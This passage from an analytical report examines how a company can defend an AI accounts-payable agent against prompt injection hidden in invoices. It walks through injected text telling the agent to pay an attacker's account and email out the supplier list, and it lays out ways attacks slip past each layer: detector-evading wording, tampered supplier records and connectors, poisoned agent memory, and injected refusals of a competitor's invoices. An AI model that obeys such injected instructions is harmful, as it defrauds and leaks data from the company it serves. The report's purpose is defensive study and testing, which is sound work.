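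**Planted test cases** are false requests that a company sends to its own approvers. Dissanayake and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether such tests keep people alert. In their experiment, they sometimes had the agent fail visibly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment a visible failure made no difference to later tasks. If the pattern is real, the extra care fades almost at once, so occasional tests won't keep approvers alert for long.

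Telling people how they did may help more. The same programmers caught 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first half, saw their results, and then caught 18 of 35 in the second half, although practice could also explain the gain. A company can also use test cases to measure how many manipulated requests its approvers miss. It has to make sure that approving a test can't start a real payment, just as the dangerous commands in the Claude Code test never ran.

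**A second approver** is common in finance, but none of these experiments tested one. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, but gives no data on how well it works. If two people each miss 30 per cent of manipulated requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 9 per cent of them. But two people who read the same screen will tend to miss the same things, and each may assume that the other has checked. The second approver adds more if she checks in a different way, such as by phoning the supplier on the number in the company's records.

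## What do the defences stop together, and what still gets through?

The text hidden in the $18,400 invoice contains instructions for the agent to pay a stranger's account and to email the supplier list outside the company. An injection detector, a robot that checks account numbers and a person who approves payments are all defences against the false payment, but the detector may be the company's only defence against the email.

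### From 1,000 false invoices to two

Suppose attackers send 1,000 such invoices and the detector blocks 90 per cent of them. The robot compares the account number with the supplier's record and stops 95 per cent of the remaining 100, which leaves five. An approver who catches 60 per cent of those leaves two. These rates are invented, since vendors rarely publish real ones, but they show why companies combine defences:

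1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 2

At $18,400 per invoice, the company loses $36,800. With only the detector, it would lose $1.84 million.

In Dines's arrangement, the person decides before the robot acts, but together they stop the same number of invoices. The person stops 60 of the 100 that pass the detector, and the robot stops 38 of the other 40.

The detector reduces how many attacks reach the robot and the approver. The robot limits what can happen, however persuasive the invoice is. The approver judges whether a payment that the rules allow should be made now, and can hold it if, for example, the goods haven't arrived. At these rates, the robot's check matters most, because 40 false payments would go through without it, compared with 20 without the detector and 5 without the approver.

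### Why the multiplication can fail

The calculation works only if each rate applies to the attacks that got past the other defences. The approver's 60 per cent must therefore be her success rate on the five invoices the robot let through. The robot accepts an account number that matches the supplier's record, so a false one passes if the attacker has already changed the record. The approver then sees two matching numbers. If she normally catches false invoices by noticing mismatched accounts, she will catch none of these, because the robot has already stopped every mismatch.

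An approver who sees only the agent's summary has a worse problem, because the text that misled the agent also influenced the summary. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents on their exposure and defences in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a report from the security vendor Adversa AI. For agents that run business processes, they think the most serious gap is that the agent requesting approval also selects the evidence. If the robot checks only that the account number has a valid format, it won't catch the mistake either, which leaves the company with one working defence instead of three.

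Attackers can also get round the detector by leaving out anything that resembles an instruction to a model. They can write a sentence such as "Please note our new bank details", which is common in genuine invoices. If all 1,000 attackers do this and the detector flags none of their messages, the robot and the approver must handle ten times as many attacks.

| Illustrative case | Left after the detector | Left after the robot | Left after the approver |
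|---|---|---|---|
| Each defence fails independently | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| The approver notices only mismatched accounts | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| The detector recognises none of the invoices | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| The robot checks only the format, and the approver trusts the agent's summary | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An extra defence adds more if it uses information the other defences don't. An approver who phones the supplier on a number she already had can discover a false change to the record that neither the detector nor the robot can identify. A rule that flags any account changed in the past 90 days would help for the same reason, as long as the attacker can't also alter the date of the change.

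### The same invoices, 100 leaks

The detector also blocks 900 of the 1,000 attempts to steal the supplier list. Suppose the agent obeys the other 100, and can read the list and send email itself. The robot handles only payments, so the email doesn't go through it. The approver sees only a payment request, possibly after the email has been sent. So the same invoices that led to two false payments also lead to 100 leaks.

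Counting leaks understates the harm they do. Each false payment costs the company another $18,400, but its list stops being secret after the first leak. Limiting what one successful attack can take therefore helps more against leaks than reducing the number of successful attacks.

OpenAI distinguishes an agent's "reachable surface", which is what it can reach, from its "effective blast radius", which is the harm that remains possible after controls are enforced. A third measure, the "maximum completed effect", is the most serious result the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For the invoice agent, with its 4,000 supplier records and unrestricted email tool, these measures differ greatly between the two harms.

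| | False payment | Supplier list |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | The payment process, through a recommendation | All 4,000 records and any email address |
| Harm left after controls | A payment that both the approver and the robot accept | The whole list in an attacker's hands |
| What the agent can complete alone | A recommendation | The leak |

Adding another payment approver would not change the last column. The company could instead have the workflow give the agent only this supplier's record, and replace the email tool with a robot that sends a standard acknowledgement to the address on file. A misled agent would then have one supplier's details and no direct way to send them to a stranger.

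Many products seem to have the same imbalance. Neelou and colleagues rate business-process agents among the best defended, but find them stronger at controlling actions than at checking outputs. Of the 100 agents they rated, 98 combined private data, untrusted content and the ability to use tools. These scores need some caution, because Adversa AI sells agent security and public evidence supports only 17 per cent of the defences the researchers credited. The rest may not work as vendors claim.

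Monitoring can't make up for missing limits on outgoing data. According to Neelou and colleagues, 38 per cent of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. The company can use an alert about a sent email to work out which suppliers to warn, but it can't get the list back.

### Attacks that avoid all three defences

A dishonest supplier can overcharge without prompt injection by billing for 100 items after delivering 80 and using his real bank account. The detector finds no instructions, the account matches and the invoice agrees with the purchase order. A rule that also checks the delivery record would catch this if the warehouse counted correctly. Otherwise the company depends on an approver who knows what arrived.

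An attacker can also tamper with a connector, the software that links the agent or robot to other systems. A tampered connector could copy every supplier record that passes through it, or change an account number after the robot has checked it. Resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on a model following malicious instructions. Neelou and colleagues find that confirmed attacks outside the laboratory are concentrated in connectors, software packages and add-on marketplaces, while most attacks that turn an injection into a harmful action are still demonstrations. A company that spends its whole security budget on checking invoices more carefully would neglect the route criminals are already known to use.

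Legitimate updates can create security gaps too. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and recommends keeping new actions switched off until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed them.

Some agents keep a memory between tasks, so an attack can continue to affect them after they have finished with the document that carried it. Suppose an invoice in March leads the agent to remember that a certain supplier's deliveries need no checking. An inflated invoice from that supplier in June can then contain nothing suspicious, so the detector will pass it, and an approver who looks only at that invoice will have no reason to connect it with the one from March.

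Injected text can also stop a payment that should go ahead. A supplier might plant text that makes the agent recommend refusing a competitor's invoices. If the company requires human approval for payments but not for refusals, nobody sees the recommendation until the competitor complains. This costs the company little money directly, but it may drive away a good supplier.

Some attacks will get past every check, so a company also needs to limit its total loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, lists useful measures in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. These include the value and speed of the transactions an agent can start, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. For example, if the robot can pay no more than $50,000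 a day to recently changed accounts, and staff reconcile payments every five working days, the company can lose at most $250,000 through those accounts before somebody checks, even if nobody recognises the attack.

### What the defences cost

Suppose the 1,000 false invoices arrive among a million genuine ones. At the earlier rates of 1 per cent false alarms and three minutes per review, staff spend 500 hours reviewing the detector's false alarms. If another 1 per cent of the genuine invoices contain a real change of bank account, the robot stops those as well, and staff spend almost 1,700 hours checking them with a ten-minute telephone call each. Having a person approve every invoice would take about 50,000 hours.

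With the detector and the robot in place, the approver reduces false payments from five to two and saves $55,200, or about $1.10 for each hour of her time. Without the robot's check, she would stop 60 false payments and save $1.1 million, or about $22 an hour. Her value against fraud therefore depends heavily on what the robot already catches.

On these figures, approving every invoice is a poor way to prevent fraud once the robot compares accounts. A company may still want these approvals to establish who is responsible or to separate duties. It could instead have staff review only the 10,000 invoices whose suppliers have recently changed their records. If all five false invoices are among them and staff still catch three, they save the same $55,200 in 500 hours, or about $110 an hour.

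Slow approval can also cost money. If the supplier offers a 2 per cent discount for prompt payment, approving the $18,400 invoice after the deadline loses the company $368.

The loss of flexibility is harder to measure in money. An agent that can send only a standard acknowledgement can't ask a supplier about an unusual item, so an employee has to do it. OpenAI acknowledges that controls which obstruct legitimate work can drive people to less governed tools, though it gives no figures. According to Neelou and colleagues, an agent that an employee has bought on a personal card lacks the sign-on rules, data-loss checks and audit records that come with a company-bought one. Very strict controls on the official agent could therefore leave the company less safe overall.

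### How quickly should agents act alone?

Dines expects companies to hand actions to agents gradually as agents become more reliable. OpenAI says companies can consider giving an agent more freedom as they gain evidence that the limits on it work. OpenAI's condition is better for security, because an agent can process a year of ordinary invoices without a mistake and still follow the instructions in the first malicious one.

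Other companies now want less human involvement. Anthropic has replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automatic classifier, and several platforms in the AI Agent Index let agents start and finish a task without a person.

These companies have a good argument against having a person approve everything, since people are slow and miss a lot. But that doesn't justify letting the agent control payments without a fixed check. A company could remove the approver for routine invoices, keep the robot's comparison with the supplier's record, and have a person handle new accounts.

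*UiPath survey says enterprises still piloting agentic AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports UiPath's survey of 590 executives and IT staff at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue and 1,000 employees. Of these respondents, 31 per cent said AI was fully embedded in their business. Among organisations already using AI, 35 per cent had limited it to selected teams and 11 per cent were still running pilots. Of all respondents, 52 per cent were concentrating on workflows that combine fixed and changing processes, and 36 per cent expected agents to play a significant role in their workflows within a year.

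This suggests that many large companies are mixing agents with conventional automation instead of replacing it. It doesn't show that they use Dines's arrangement, since a mixed workflow may have no approver and may let the agent carry out the final action. The reported questions also didn't cover attacks or losses, so the survey provides no evidence about safety.

UiPath also found that 89 per cent of respondents whose companies had fully embedded orchestration said their agents met or exceeded the expected return. UiPath sells orchestration, and Lagonsin gives no equivalent figure for the other companies. Companies that have connected all their systems may also be better run, so the orchestration may not have caused the good results.

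### Does the argument for robots depend on who sells them?

UiPath profits when customers follow its advice to keep robots in their processes, so the security argument is more convincing when it comes from people without that interest. OpenAI, which sells agents and not RPA robots, recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit and enforcing payment thresholds at the payment itself. It also says that a model's review should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The experiments on CaMeL and FIDES also support separating the model that reads untrusted text from the ordinary code that controls actions.

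OpenAI has an interest in reassuring corporate buyers, and its guide offers advice instead of measurements. But OpenAI would also benefit if agents were given more to do, so its support for limits outside the agent is some evidence in their favour.

The argument that holds up is narrower than UiPath's sales case, because it requires fixed code that the agent can't change, but not necessarily an RPA robot. An accounting system could compare the account number with the supplier's record before releasing any payment. That would be better in one respect, because it would also check payments from employees and other vendors' agents, while a robot checks only the payments that pass through it.

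Robots remain useful where an old accounting system has no programming interface or the company can't add a rule to it. A buyer should ask UiPath what a proposed robot would do that a check in the payment system could not. If it would only enter the payment, the company may be paying for convenience rather than security.

### What AIUC-1 tests

UiPath cites a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025, as evidence that its agents are safe. The standard covers security, reliability, data protection and other risks specific to agents. It calls for prompt-injection tests and outside testing of an agent's tool calls, both at least every three months. The tool-call testing includes attempts to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information.

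An AIUC-1 certificate is more relevant to the invoice than a general security certificate, but an agent can apparently earn one without an approval step. The standard's requirement on unsafe tool calls lists transaction caps as something a vendor should do and human approval as something it may do. AIUC describes approval as a supplemental control in its example of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund. Making approval optional is reasonable for a standard that covers many kinds of agent, but a buyer can't take the certificate as proof that a person reviews payments.

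According to UiPath's *Govern every AI agent, model, and action on one trusted control plane*, the audit firm Schellman ran more than 2,000 adversarial scenarios against three products: Agents, Autopilot and IXP, which extracts data from documents. The scenarios covered prompt injection, data theft, invented answers and misuse of tools. However, AIUC, which is the better authority on its own procedure, says that it conducts the technical tests itself while outside auditors assess the controls. The difference matters because AIUC, unlike Schellman, owns the standard.

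In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises the concern that AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. That is a real incentive to be strict, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC has sold on those agents.

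AIUC also has a close relationship with vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC helps a company fix gaps before testing it, so AIUC is partly testing the results of its own advice. UiPath also became a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1 on 19 November 2025 (UiPath, 2025) and announced its certification on 9 March 2026 (UiPath, 2026). Vendors know things that the people writing a standard need to learn, so this isn't improper in itself, but it makes the certificate less independent than UiPath's phrase "independently proven" suggests.

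UiPath doesn't give a success rate for the 2,000 attacks, and readers can learn little from the number of attacks alone. Even if all 2,000 had failed, a true success rate of 0.15 per cent would produce that result about one time in 20. This calculation also assumes that real attackers try the same kinds of attack as the testers. AIUC-1 may discourage vendors from publishing a success rate, because those following it are supposed to limit disclosure of performance metrics that could help attackers. A vendor could still show the figures to customers in confidence.

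Neelou and colleagues argue that certificates, including AIUC-1, reveal almost nothing about an agent's defences. Excluding monitoring, they found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences. They attribute this to certification audits examining the company, for example its staff access and incident procedures. This explanation fits older certificates such as SOC 2, which covers a service company's general controls, better than it fits AIUC-1, which includes test attacks on the agent. But AIUC agrees that a certificate can't show whether a particular customer has configured its agent properly.

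### Testing the whole arrangement

UiPath's list of certified products doesn't name its robots or its approval steps. None of the vendors discussed here appears to have published results from attacks on an agent, an approver and a robot working together. Results for a standard product would be of limited use to a customer anyway, because Neelou and colleagues found that the same platform can score very differently before and after a customer configures it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

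A company can learn more by attacking a copy of its own process, set up with test bank accounts and mailboxes. It would send the copy false invoices and keep separate counts of payments made and records leaked, because a single pass rate would not distinguish two false payments from 100 leaks.

The test should also show whether the defences share a weakness. If the detector blocks an attack, the company doesn't know whether the robot would have stopped it too. It could find out by running some attacks with the detector switched off. The approver has to be tested on separate cases, because only five of the 1,000 invoices in the example would reach her after the robot's check, too few to measure how well she does. The company could prepare more invoices that pass the robot's check, for instance by first making a false change to the supplier's record in the test system.

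A company would have to run about 1,500 attack attempts without a single success to show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the success rate is below the example's 0.2 per cent. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the test and to the system as it was that day. AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds. If a company's agents switch to new models automatically, its results could therefore be out of date before the next quarterly test.
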